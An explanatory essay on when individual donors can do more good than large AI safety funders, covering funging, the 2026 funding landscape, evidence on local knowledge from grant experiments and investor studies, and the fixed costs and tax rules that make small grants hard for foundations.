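# Where individual donors can outdo large funders in AI safety: local knowledge and small grants

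## What is the claim, and who funds AI safety today?

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the work outside AI companies and governments runs on charitable grants, and a few large funders supply most of that money. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Someone with $5,000 or $50,000 a year to give may wonder what their money can add.

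One answer is that an individual donor does better than a large funder in only two situations. In the first, the donor knows something about a person or project that the funder doesn't, for instance that a former colleague who wants six months to pursue a research question reliably finishes what they start. In the second, the grant is too small to justify the funder's time reviewing it. The two often occur together, since a newcomer whom only friends can vouch for rarely needs much money. But they are separate claims, because better information helps with gifts of any size, and a donor without it can still fill a gap in small grants if they read the applications.

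### Funging and the funding bar

The counterfactual value of a donation is what it changes compared with what would have happened without it. A funder's funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant. Funging happens when one donor's gift leads another funder to give less to the same recipient and spend the money elsewhere.

Suppose a research group needs $500,000 and a large funder intends to pay all of it. The group's work does 5 points of good per dollar, and the funder supports only projects that do at least 2. An individual gives the group $10,000, expecting to add 50,000 points. The funder notices, cuts its own grant to $490,000, and gives the spare $10,000 to the weakest project that still meets its minimum. The group still has $500,000, so the donation adds only 20,000 points, all through a project the donor may never have heard of. It would have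 added the full 50,000 if it had gone to a researcher whose work also did 5 points of good per dollar and whom nobody else would have funded.

In general, if v is the value per dollar at the recipient, b is the large funder's bar and f is the fraction of the gift that the funder offsets, each dollar is worth (1 − f)v + fb. That exceeds b only when v is above b and f is below 1, so the donor needs a project that is better than the funder's bar but that the funder has not fully funded. A funder with perfect information and unlimited staff would already have funded all such projects. The claim that individuals can do better than large funders therefore depends on explaining why any remain. Two possible reasons are that the funder doesn't know about them and that they are too small to be worth its staff's time.

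### From small donors to large funders

Donors had an easier choice in the early years of AI safety. Large donors were scarce, so someone who wanted to support the field only had to compare several organisations that were short of money. Small donors paid a substantial part of the budget of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the decade after Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000.

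Alex Flint argued in 2018 that this had changed. Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others, had taken up AI safety, and they seemed ready to spend more than the existing organisations could absorb. Funders now asked whether a project was useful enough to fund, whereas earlier donors had ranked projects against each other. Flint advised individual donors to look among small, new organisations and to treat a grant as something like a hiring decision, asking which people it would bring into the field. He based this advice on a rough reconstruction of how the first institutions had grown, and presented it as early thinking.

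AI safety funding has grown enormously since then. Donations totalled around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on high-impact work. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August. A $90,000 gift would have been about 1% of all AI safety donations in 2017, but it is less than 0.01% of what Coefficient is on track to commit in 2026.

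Coefficient's grants have grown too. Most of its grants above $20 million to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

### The large funders in November 2026

The table follows the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a grantmaking platform that is itself one of the smaller funders. Staff numbers include only people working on AI safety and a share of support staff.

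| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 75 | The funder's own projection |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 3 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 18 | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 11 | An upper limit that covers all its causes |
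| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100m | 12 | A plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 10 | Mostly grants it has already recommended |

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses any from major AI companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn.

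Most of the 2026 column is a forecast, and the OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. The 2025 column has problems too. Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient differs from Coefficient's own $351 million because Manifund drew on two public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Some money is also counted twice, where one funder pays another.

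Even so, most of the money in the table comes from Coefficient, about three quarters in 2025 and nearly three fifths in 2026. Counting by organisation understates the concentration, because Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Seven smaller funders in Manifund's digest expect to give about $138 million between them.

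Hazell (2026) guessed in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do that job. Coefficient says limited staff time is the main thing keeping it from doing more, and that it will continue to refuse many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. This is direct evidence that good projects go without its money, though it doesn't show outsiders which ones.

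### Money from AI companies and their staff

Much more may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three channels from that stock to charity:

- The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. It has announced no timetable for spending them.
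- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, on an estimate by the news site TechCrunch. The company matches those pledges at one to three shares for each share, which would add roughly $53 billion.
- The seven co-founders have promised 80% of their own holdings, or $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic's filing calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders may have to wait until November, according to Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Some of the stock will then go into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose owners take a tax deduction when they contribute and recommend grants later. The law does not require these accounts to pay out a minimum amount each year.

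This money is also not specifically for AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to giving of all kinds. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, put the figure at about $40 billion if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. A tenth of Ransohoff's sum would be about twice the 2026 total in the table, but nobody knows what share will go to AI safety, and it could be a hundredth or a third.

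The Anthropic employees who have pledged donations are individual donors too. About half of the company's roughly 5,300 staff take part in the pledge scheme, so the $23 billion pledged averages nearly $9 million each, before the company's match. Many of them probably know AI researchers better than a foundation's staff can. If local knowledge is a real advantage, some of the people who have it are about to become rich, which would leave fewer opportunities for a donor with $10,000 and similar contacts.

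### Does a small donor match a large one?

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, defended small donors during an earlier period of plentiful funding. Todd (2021), *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, begins by arguing that a small donor's marginal dollar does roughly as much good as a large funder's. Coefficient had recently given $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. If a reader adds $1,000, then either the centre has $1,000 more, which does about as much good as the last $1,000 of Coefficient's grant, or Coefficient gives $1,000 less next time and spends it on something else that meets its funding bar. The small donor needs to do no research beyond looking through a grants database.

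Carl Shulman had reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*. In a donor lottery, participants pool their money, and each one's chance of deciding where all of it goes is proportional to their contribution. A donor who puts in $1,000 can get a 1 in 100 chance of allocating $100,000, which is enough to justify proper research. So if large donors did more good per dollar, small donors could match them in expectation by entering a lottery.

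Todd then listed ways an individual might do better than parity. Two of them make up the claim: supporting people whom grantmakers have never met, and making grants too small for grantmakers to investigate. He also listed funding organisations that cannot take large gifts from foundations, funding causes that no grantmaker covers, and spending on one's own training or productivity. He urged people able to give between $100,000 and $2 million a year to consider acting as "angel" donors, doing a day or two of research each month and making grants that larger funders could later scale up if they went well. He warned that large funders have already rejected many of the organisations that advertise a funding gap. He recommended that donors with little time and no unusual leads give to a fund.

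A "red team" reply, an attempt to find flaws in Todd's argument, appeared in November 2021. It assumed that somebody has already funded the good opportunities, which leaves a small donor little reason to think a project good if Coefficient has not funded it, or to add money if Coefficient has. The reply also disputed the step about funging. It argued that this step holds only if a large funder spends a fixed sum each year, so that every dollar a small donor saves it goes to the next project. A funder that pays for everything above a fixed bar has no next project waiting, and one short of staff may leave the saved dollar in the bank. The reply argued that a staff shortage was the most likely case, noting that the effective altruism movement was then spending only about 1% of its capital a year.

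Todd answered that large donors intend to give their money away eventually, so extra money slightly lowers the bar for funding over time and still does some good. In his illustration, large donors hold $10 billion, the first $1 billion spent returns 1,000 to 1, and the next $10 billion returns 100 to 1. An extra $1 million from small donors then returns 100 to 1, which is less than the 190 to 1 average on the original $10 billion but the same as the large donors' last dollar.

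Evidence published since 2021 supports the reply's description of the funders. In an 80,000 Hours guide meant to recruit grantmakers, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, says that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have moved usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder, and both have reason to stress the shortage because they want to recruit. If he is right, a small donor who frees up Coefficient's money in 2026 by topping up a famous organisation is paying for a delayed grant. It is then too generous to count the donor's dollar as equal to Coefficient's. The shortage also makes it more likely that worthwhile projects go unexamined, which strengthens the case for finding one that nobody has funded. The reply ended by recommending small grants and support for individuals the donor knows, so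 its disagreement with Todd is almost entirely about donors who have no special opportunity.

An unsigned blog post, *Four Perspectives on Small Donors in EA*, orders the options differently. At the top are grants that large institutions cannot make, such as a $5,800 political donation for pandemic prevention. Using local knowledge is second, preferably with something like $1 million from a donor lottery. According to the post, giving to organisations that large donors already support has little merit. The post is under 400 words long and gives almost no argument for this order. One possible argument is that a funder can get to know more applicants by hiring more people, but hiring cannot lift the legal cap on what one person may give a candidate.

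The red-team reply added a related group, projects that would embarrass a large foundation, although Todd doubted that this group mattered much. Both groups are exceptions to the claim that individuals have an advantage only through knowledge or small size, because a large funder may know all about such a project and have ample time to review it, and still not fund it.

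## What can an individual donor know that a professional grantmaker does not?

A large foundation may avoid a project that would embarrass it, but it may also fail to fund a good project because nobody there knows how good it is. Some individual donors do know because they have local knowledge, which is what a donor learns about a person or project through direct acquaintance and a distant grantmaker cannot easily find out.

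The prospects of an early-stage project depend heavily on whether its founders can carry it out. Someone who knows the founders often has much more information about this than a grantmaker does, as Jeff Kaufman noted in *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?* (2024). Kaufman is a private donor whose own work Coefficient Giving funds. According to Longview's *Should you donate through funds* (2025), grantmakers may read tens of pages in a single investigation and talk to many members of an organisation, as well as to people who have worked with them. That method suits organisations that already have staff and a track record, and early-stage projects often have neither.

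### Kinds of local knowledge

The most detailed knowledge comes from working with someone or supervising them. Manifund distributes donors' money among regrantors, who make grants on their own judgement. One of them, Gavin Leech, runs the research firm Arb. In a public note on a grant to a researcher who had worked on several Arb projects, Leech predicted that getting the results to readers would be the weakest part. Leech thought the researcher could do the slog of writing conference papers but didn't seem motivated by it, so a collaborator might help. Few applicants would write this about themselves. Leech also declared the working relationship as a conflict of interest.

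Friends and mentors may also know about a project before the person behind it asks for money, when a funder that waits for applications cannot see it. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker, who made eight Manifund grants worth about $51,000 in 2023, writes that he believes three of the recipients asked for funding only because of him. One was Robert Long, who received $7,200 for research on whether AI systems could be conscious and now directs Eleos AI, an organisation devoted to that subject.

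Some donors know a technical niche. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of AI models. His grants on Manifund include $11,000 for a month's research on models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reach their answers, and $2,000 for a dataset on the same problem. A generalist would have to ask someone like Nanda whether that work was good. In *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* (2024), Austin Chen, who helps run Manifund, recommended a $6,400 project on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into separate features. He admitted that he knew little about the merits of the research but trusted its supervisor, a past grantee.

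Others know a city, a country or a language. Ryan Kidd heads MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. When he reviewed an Australian project, he drew on five years of attending conferences there, the performance of about a dozen Australians whom MATS had accepted, and one person's organising, which he had seen at several events. He also knew that Australians can get American and British work visas fairly easily, so people trained there can move to where the jobs are. A donor who reads Chinese can check a project like the $1,500 explainer on China's national computer emergency response team that Becker funded, while most American grantmakers would have to rely on the writer.

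Colleagues, mentors, course staff and employees of AI companies are therefore the people most likely to have local knowledge. Most of the people on Manifund's 2026 list of regrantors it would like to recruit fit this description, including researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, founders of research groups, and people who run training programmes. Under "people with interesting networks" the list named only one person, a college student, and said it needed more. The people on such lists tend to know each other, and Manifund also hopes to recruit staff from the grantmakers Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic. If a donor knows a promising researcher in that circle, a grantmaker may already have met the same person socially. A donor in a city that no grantmaker visits may know researchers whom grantmakers have not met.

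A software engineer who has never worked in AI safety, follows it online and hears about organisations through their fundraising appeals has almost no local knowledge, however closely they read. A researcher whose only contacts have salaried jobs and don't need grants also has almost none.

### Why donors cannot easily pass it on

Economists call information hard if people can write it down and send it up a hierarchy, as with accounts, and soft if they pick it up in person and struggle to put it into numbers. *Is Hard and Soft Information Substitutable?* (Bai and Massa, 2021) uses this distinction to study fund managers. Much of what a supervisor knows about a junior researcher is soft. After a year together, the supervisor may be confident that this person notices their own mistakes but have only two small anecdotes as evidence. A grantmaker who has to defend a decision to colleagues would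 have only those anecdotes to show them.

Another problem with references is that the referee knows money depends on the answer. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020) reports a field experiment in Amravati, a city in western India, that measured how much this matters. The researchers recruited 1,345 owners of very small businesses, mostly tailors, shopkeepers and food sellers, and put them in groups of about five neighbours. Each owner ranked the group by how much a $100 grant would raise each member's profits. The researchers then gave grants to a random third of the owners and tracked the results.

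Neighbours were good at predicting which owners would profit most from a grant. The average grant raised monthly profit by about 9.5% of its value, but grants to owners whom neighbours had ranked in the top third raised it by 24% to 30%. Choosing recipients by these rankings would have roughly tripled the return on the money. The rankings also added to the facts a lender could collect, since among owners with similar backgrounds and businesses, monthly returns were still 18 to 36 percentage points higher in the top third than in the bottom third. Masetto and Ubfal (2023) reran the analysis for the Institute for Replication and found one minor coding error, but the main results held.

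The researchers had told half of the owners that the rankings would decide who got grants. In that half, the correlation between rankings and true outcomes was 30% to 34% lower, because people favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends. Paying people for accuracy considerably improved their reports about others. Having them report in front of their neighbours did not help once grants were at stake. A grantmaker asking for a reference is normally in the worst of these positions, since money is at stake and nobody pays the referee for accuracy.

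These owners knew one another far better than most donors know a researcher. On average, any two group members had visited each other 22 times in the previous month. A grant also affects a shop's profits within months, whereas the value of research may stay unclear for years. But the experiment is unusually relevant to donors because it tested whether acquaintances could predict what a small grant would achieve.

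### What screening is worth: an illustration

An invented example shows how much a donor's judgement can matter. Suppose 100 people each ask for the same sum. Grants to ten of them would do 5 times as much good per dollar as a large funder requires, and grants to the other ninety would do 0.2 times as much. A donor who chooses at random would on average do 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68 times as much good per dollar as the large funder requires.

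Now suppose the donor knows these people, and so recognises eight of the ten strong applicants and wrongly approves only nine of the ninety weak ones. Their 17 grants produce 8 × 5 + 9 × 0.2 = 41.8, or 2.46 per dollar. That is almost two and a half times the bar, even though more than half of the grants go to weak projects.

| Who chooses | Share of strong people approved | Share of weak people approved | Value per dollar (bar = 1) |
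|---|---|---|---|
| A random draw | Equal | Equal | 0.68 |
| A donor who knows the applicants | 80% | 10% | 2.46 |
| The same donor, missing nobody strong | 100% | 10% | 2.73 |
| The same donor, better at refusing | 80% | 5% | 3.27 |
| Strangers who recommend freely | 80% | 40% | 1.07 |
| The donor, after others have funded eight of the ten strong people | 80% | 10% | 0.92 |

Because weak applicants are so numerous, a donor gains more from halving their wrong approvals than from catching every strong applicant. A colleague's most useful knowledge may therefore be a reason to reject someone. The donor can still make a fair number of mistakes, since their average would stay above the bar until they approved 40 of the 90 weak applicants. This calculation assumes that they judge friends as strictly as strangers, which the Indian owners did not.

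The row on strangers helps explain why a foundation gives little weight to a tip from someone it doesn't know. Suppose its correspondents together recommend 80% of strong people but also 40% of weak ones, because most of them are recommending friends. A recommendation is then worth 1.07 on average, which hardly justifies the time it takes to read. A careful donor might be right far more often, but the foundation cannot tell that donor's letter from the rest.

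In the last row, the donor's judgement is the same but the pool of projects is worse. Zach Stein-Perlman calls this the winner's curse in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026). If others could have funded a project, a donor's money makes a difference only where they chose not to, and they may have had reasons. Stein-Perlman recommends checking with grantmakers who might know more, and they often do. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small AI safety grants until it closed in 2026, wrote in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that the fund's assessments could include private information it could not share. Other funders often did not ask whether it had rejected a project. A donor may know how someone works but not know about a complaint the fund received.

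### Why not just tell a large funder?

A donor who finds something good to fund could tell a large funder, which can check the idea, pay for all of it and continue for years. If the funder pays, the donor has done the same good and can spend their own money on something else.

For a project that needs a lot of money, a small donor does more good by telling a large funder about it than by giving. Stein-Perlman calculates that steering $1 million to something ten times as good as the funding bar, when the money would otherwise have gone to something at the bar, creates $9 million of value. No donor with $10,000 can match that by giving. The disagreement is about smaller projects. In one of them, a gift and a tip to a funder came at almost the same time.

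In 2023 Leech and a collaborator summarised every live AI safety project they could find. They worked unpaid and later failed to get retroactive funding. *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech's Manifund proposal for a new edition, offered a basic 80-hour update for $8,000, a more carefully checked one for $13,000, or that plus a section on academic work and a polished report for policy readers for $17,000. Nanda granted the $8,000. Leech had convinced him that the earlier edition still had enough readers to be worth updating, and Nanda expected readers to point out most of the errors in a cheap version.

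Chen was already writing his post about five small projects when Nanda's grant arrived. He published it on 28 October 2024, and Matt Putz, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, learned of the review from the post. Putz replied that Coefficient planned to recommend $5,000 and that Leech had already raised about $10,000 when Putz's team found the project. By the time Putz replied, Leech had announced on the project page that a private donor had offered to cover the remainder, asked people to stop sending money and reported that work had started. Manifund has since written that Coefficient "fund[ed] the rest", which leaves out the other donors.

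The early money clearly saved time, because Leech could start without applying to Coefficient or waiting for its decision. Putz said the project would have been eligible for one of Coefficient's open calls and that a decision would have taken significantly less than three months. Chen had vaguely known of the call but hadn't thought it suited the review. He guessed that an application might take anywhere from three hours to two days, a noticeable addition to an 80-hour job.

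It is much less certain that the review also needed the early money to exist. Coefficient's $5,000 would not have covered the cheapest version, but Putz's team chose that sum knowing that others had already paid, and might have given more if they hadn't. Leech had also done the previous edition unpaid. The grant did not cause the tip either, since Chen had started his post before he heard of the grant. Coefficient's $5,000 may have made the least difference, because a private donor had already promised to fill the gap. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* covers the field at about an hour per entry.

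The case also favours tips, because it involved little private knowledge. Anyone could read the 2023 edition and see how people had received it, so Putz did not need to trust Chen's opinion of Leech. A tip about a former student with no publications gives a grantmaker much less to check. The easier it is for others to check the evidence for a project, the stronger the argument for passing it on to a grantmaker. The donor's own money matters most when the evidence is their impression of a person.

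Stein-Perlman would much rather have a personal budget of $300,000 than a sympathetic donor with the same sum, because persuading a donor means writing a document, holding a call, waiting, and perhaps starting again with somebody else. Someone with their own budget can promise the money immediately. Sometimes a project needs only that promise to go ahead, and the person who made it can often find another donor to pay.

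A gift can also make a tip more credible, because the donor has put money behind their opinion. When Timaeus, a research group that studies how AI models develop during training, was starting out, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger funded it through Manifund and wrote down his reasons. Two other regrantors added money because of his endorsement. Manifund says the regrantors' public explanations helped when Timaeus applied to larger funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But Manifund was recruiting new regrantors when it said this, and it is hard to know how those applications would have gone otherwise. Even so, a donor with $5,000 whose friend needs $60,000 can both pay for the first month and write to a large funder the same day.

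### Evidence from investors

Finance has more evidence on whether being close to something helps people judge it, because researchers can compare an investor's nearby holdings with their distant ones. Coval and Moskowitz's *The Geography of Investment* (2001) made this comparison for American mutual funds, using quarterly holdings from 1975 to 1994. It matched each fund manager's location to the headquarters of the companies in the fund, and counted a company as local if it was within about sixty miles.

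Fund managers' local holdings earned on average 2.67 percentage points a year more than their distant ones, according to Chicago Booth's *A Local Information Advantage*, an account by Moskowitz's university. The local stocks they held went on to beat the local stocks they avoided by 3 points a year after adjusting for risk. A regional boom should have lifted both groups, so the managers seem to have known which local companies to choose.

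Small funds with few holdings gained most from investing nearby, as did older funds and those in remote towns. The largest funds gained nothing. Moskowitz suspected that "perhaps a handful of managers in the smaller markets" produced much of the effect, by moving in the same circles as local chief executives. The managers who were best at choosing local stocks tilted their portfolios towards them by as much as 20% to 25%.

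Personal ties may matter more than distance. *The Small World of Investing*, by Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, found that fund managers did better on companies whose board members shared their educational background than on their other investments. A portfolio copying the connected holdings beat one copying the unconnected holdings by up to 7.8% a year, with the gains concentrated around company news. Bai and Massa found that meeting in person mattered too. During the lockdowns of 2020, funds that had previously invested close to home reduced their local holdings and did worse than funds that had invested further away. Bai and Massa traced the missing information to places such as cafés, restaurants and gyms, and concluded that video calls had not replaced meeting in person.

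*Has Local Informational Advantage Disappeared?* (Bernile, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) found that much of the original advantage had gone after companies began to publish more. In 2000 the American securities regulator barred companies from giving important news to favoured investors before everyone else. A 2002 law tightened financial reporting, and the internet made company filings easy to read. Institutions held about 8% more of their local companies than expected in the late 1990s, and about 4% more after the turn of the millennium. Their local holdings also stopped outperforming. Over periods shorter than a quarter, however, the local stocks they bought still beat the local stocks they sold by 0.21 to 0.34 percentage points.

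Once a researcher has published good work, or a project has posted a public application, being close to them gives a donor little beyond an early look. The donor's lasting advantage is knowing what people don't publish, such as how someone handles a failed experiment.

An individual donor should find it easier to gain an advantage than a fund manager does. The fund manager has to know more than the whole market, whose prices already reflect what other investors know, while the donor only has to know more than a few dozen grantmakers. But fund managers see their results every quarter, so those without an advantage can find out, and donors rarely get comparable feedback. Individual investors, who resemble donors more than fund managers do, have a doubtful record even with that feedback.

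American households also favour nearby companies. HKUST's *Individual investors and local bias* (2011) reports that a typical household holds about 30% of its portfolio in companies based within 250 miles, though only 12% of companies are that close. Two studies of household investing from 1991 to 1996 reach different conclusions about whether this preference reflects knowledge. In *Local Does as Local Is*, Ivković and Weisbenner found that the average household earned 3.7% a year more on its local holdings than on its distant ones. The gap was larger for companies outside the S&P 500, where information is scarcer. Seasholes and Zhu (2010), in *Individual Investors and Local Bias*, found that portfolios of local holdings earned no abnormal return. The local stocks that households bought did worse than the local stocks they sold, including where private information should have helped most.

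Seasholes and Zhu built monthly portfolios from households' actual holdings and trades to measure performance, and said their conclusions directly contradicted earlier work. If they are right, ordinary investors mistook familiarity for knowledge. Professionals can make the same mistake. According to Treasury & Risk's *Home state bias problem for funds* (2012), three researchers at Indiana University's Kelley School found that managers of more than 2,000 funds held 12% more stock from their home states than from others, and attributed about $31 billion a year of investment to familiarity.

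### Most donors do not have this edge

Donors are at similar risk of mistaking familiarity for knowledge, partly because they may know an organisation only through its newsletter. EA Funds, which runs pooled funds for small donors, argued in 2026 that a person giving alone is more likely to see organisations with communications staff and established networks than projects that have barely started. Solo donors who don't see a good range of opportunities therefore tend to fund what is easiest to find, which EA Funds called "disproportionately what least needs a marginal dollar".

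Longview says most people should give through funds, but both it and EA Funds make an exception for donors with good contacts. Longview's example is a donor who knows someone who could try out a promising idea with $30,000. Longview runs several funds, and EA Funds was raising money for a new one when it wrote this, so neither had a commercial reason to send donors elsewhere. The exception therefore deserves more weight than the general advice, which depends on costs and convenience as well as on knowledge.

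People with excellent contacts can also overestimate how much those contacts help. Becker had run a prestigious fellowship and expected his unusually large professional network to be his advantage as a regrantor, but he later wrote that he had been "pretty wrong about my edge". Only one of his eight grants, the one to Long, came from private knowledge he would have had anyway. Only one other came from asking his network for recommendations, and the person who recommended it had already funded the same recipient.

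Becker suggested several explanations. He thought opportunities came more from in-person conversations than from having a talented network, and he had been unusually isolated that year. His budget of about $50,000 was too small for people to bring him ideas such as a new organisation for a particular founder. His contacts were also not in the habit of looking for things to fund. He still stands by most of the grants, several of which later attracted significant money from others, but he credited them mostly to his willingness to consider small or awkward projects and to encourage people to apply.

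Kaufman similarly felt that he and his wife, Julia, had generally failed to use their freedom as independent donors, mainly because comparing opportunities takes so much work. Both work full time on problems they consider important, and they have mostly given to funds. Kaufman also worried that if people turned many of their friendships and working relationships into possible grants, the social harm would outweigh the benefit. A donor with a full-time job elsewhere may realistically gain local knowledge of one or two people over several years.

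## Why do large funders pass over small grants?

A donor who knows nobody in AI safety can still find good projects that large funders have passed over, because some projects need too little money to justify the funder's effort. Every grant has a fixed cost in staff time, legal checks and payment work. A few thousand dollars of staff time hardly matters on a $500,000 grant but can equal more than half of a $5,000 one.

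### The steps of a foundation grant

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, usually makes a grant in five stages, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. An investigator identifies a possible recipient, talks to them and writes a short note for senior colleagues. Coefficient finds most of its recipients itself and runs open calls only occasionally. If the colleagues agree, the investigator studies the plan, the budget and the likely problems, which typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the recipient's time. The investigator then sends a longer write-up to their manager and senior leadership, who often decide within a week or two. Next, Coefficient recommends the grant to an outside body, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, which does the legal checks and pays the recipient. After payment, the investigator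 asks for updates, commonly every six months, and a renewal requires another investigation.

Large funders save time on smaller grants mainly by investigating them less. In an early account of its process, Coefficient said it put more work into larger and higher-stakes grants. Today a complex multi-year grant usually takes four to six months to investigate, while some small grants involve no check-ins. The other steps shrink much less. An introductory call lasts about as long for a $5,000 request as for a $5 million one. Somebody has to write the case, a senior person has to read it, and a grants team has to collect bank details and prepare an agreement. The time to payment depends more on the type of recipient. In 2024 the median was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad.

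The recipient also spends 20 hours getting the grant, whatever its size. If their time is worth $50 an hour, that is $1,000 of time, which is a fifth of a $5,000 grant but only 0.2% of a $500,000 one. Some people with small projects will reasonably decide not to apply.

Some senior staff at Coefficient hold a small pool of money that they can commit without the standard approval. A 2017 rule also let each programme officer put up to a tenth of their grantmaking, after a much shorter review, into grants that the organisation's leaders might not have supported even if they had known more. These exceptions matter because senior staff's time can be scarcer than junior staff's. One of Coefficient's AI governance grantmakers wrote in 2025 that grants waited for senior staff to sign them off, so junior staff spent longer on each case to make it easy to approve. In May 2026 the same person added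 that it was no longer accurate to describe Coefficient as slow.

### Paying a person instead of a charity

American tax law adds to the fixed cost when the funder is a private foundation, typically a charity financed by one family or company. A foundation must pay a 20% tax on any "taxable expenditure", and a manager who knowingly agrees to one can owe a further 5%, according to Tax Notes' *Sec. 4945 Taxes on taxable expenditures*. A grant to an individual for travel, study or similar purposes is a taxable expenditure unless it meets several conditions.

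The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, explains the rules for private foundations' grants to individuals in *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*. The foundation must choose recipients on an objective and nondiscriminatory basis, under a procedure that the IRS has approved in advance. The grant must be a scholarship, a prize, or money for a specific purpose such as producing a report or improving a skill. The pool of candidates must be broad, and nobody on the selection committee may stand to benefit privately from choosing one candidate over another. In one ruling, the IRS found that a trust that gave preference to its founder's relatives in awarding scholarships did not meet the requirements.

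These rules make it hard for a foundation to act on the sort of knowledge an individual donor has. A trustee who is sure that a former student deserves six months' salary cannot simply have the foundation pay it. The foundation also cannot give the money to a charity on the understanding that it will go to the student, because the charity has to choose the recipient independently. An individual donor can send the student money directly without this paperwork, though in the United States they cannot deduct the gift from their taxes.

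Foundations usually need advance approval only once, because the IRS assesses the foundation's whole system and its approval covers later programmes that use much the same procedures. A foundation that supports 50 researchers can spread the work and expense of applying over all of them, while one considering its first grant to an individual has to justify the whole application with that grant. Supervision continues for every recipient, according to the IRS's *Advance approval of private foundation grants*. The foundation needs a progress report at least once a year and must investigate if none arrives. It also has to keep records of how it assessed each person and of any relationship between that person and the foundation.

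A private foundation must follow rules known as expenditure responsibility when it funds an organisation that is not a public charity, such as a company or an informal group. Many early-stage projects fall into this category. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* allows the inquiry before the grant to vary with the grant's size. But every grant needs a written agreement signed by an officer of the recipient, annual reports from the recipient, and an entry on the foundation's tax return. For a foreign organisation, the foundation can use an affidavit or a lawyer's opinion to show that the agreement is strict enough, according to the IRS's *Grants by private foundations*. One foundation left a grant off its annual return and corrected the mistake after the deadline, and the IRS still treated the whole grant as taxable.

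A funder that already has such procedures can pay people quickly, as Coefficient's 22 days for individuals show. Legal rules therefore better explain why some foundations never start paying individuals than why Coefficient makes few small grants. Public charities are exempt from these rules but can also find it awkward to pay individuals. According to Manifund, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which belonged to a public charity, said it closed in 2026 partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work.

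### Estimates of the fixed cost

In 2019 one of that fund's managers estimated that each grant cost $2,000 to $3,000 to process. The manager assumed that the work took all of one person's time and half of another's, and that each could earn $150,000 a year elsewhere. With about $18,000 in tax on each salary, the total came to $252,000 a year for fewer than 100 grants. The manager guessed that processing one more grant would cost about half the average, or $1,000 to $2,000.

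Other people thought this estimate was too high. One calculated that it implied 12 to 24 hours of processing for each extra grant, which seemed more than moving money and keeping accounts would need. Another objected to counting everything the staff could have earned elsewhere, since a charity loses only the salary it pays and whatever the person would otherwise have donated. On that basis the annual cost was $112,500, or a little over $1,100 a grant at 100 grants a year. The manager still preferred to count the whole salary.

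None of these figures includes the time spent deciding whom to fund. Another estimate from EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, put staff costs at about $750 a grant and valued the unpaid time of a typical team of four fund managers at $2,000 to $4,000, for a total of $2,750 to $4,750. The fund's managers were willing in principle to make grants of any size, but one recalled that the charity handling its operations preferred not to make grants below about $2,000. In 2019 the threshold had been $10,000, and a critic complained that people could get $10,000 more easily than $1,000 and so would be encouraged to ask for more than they needed.

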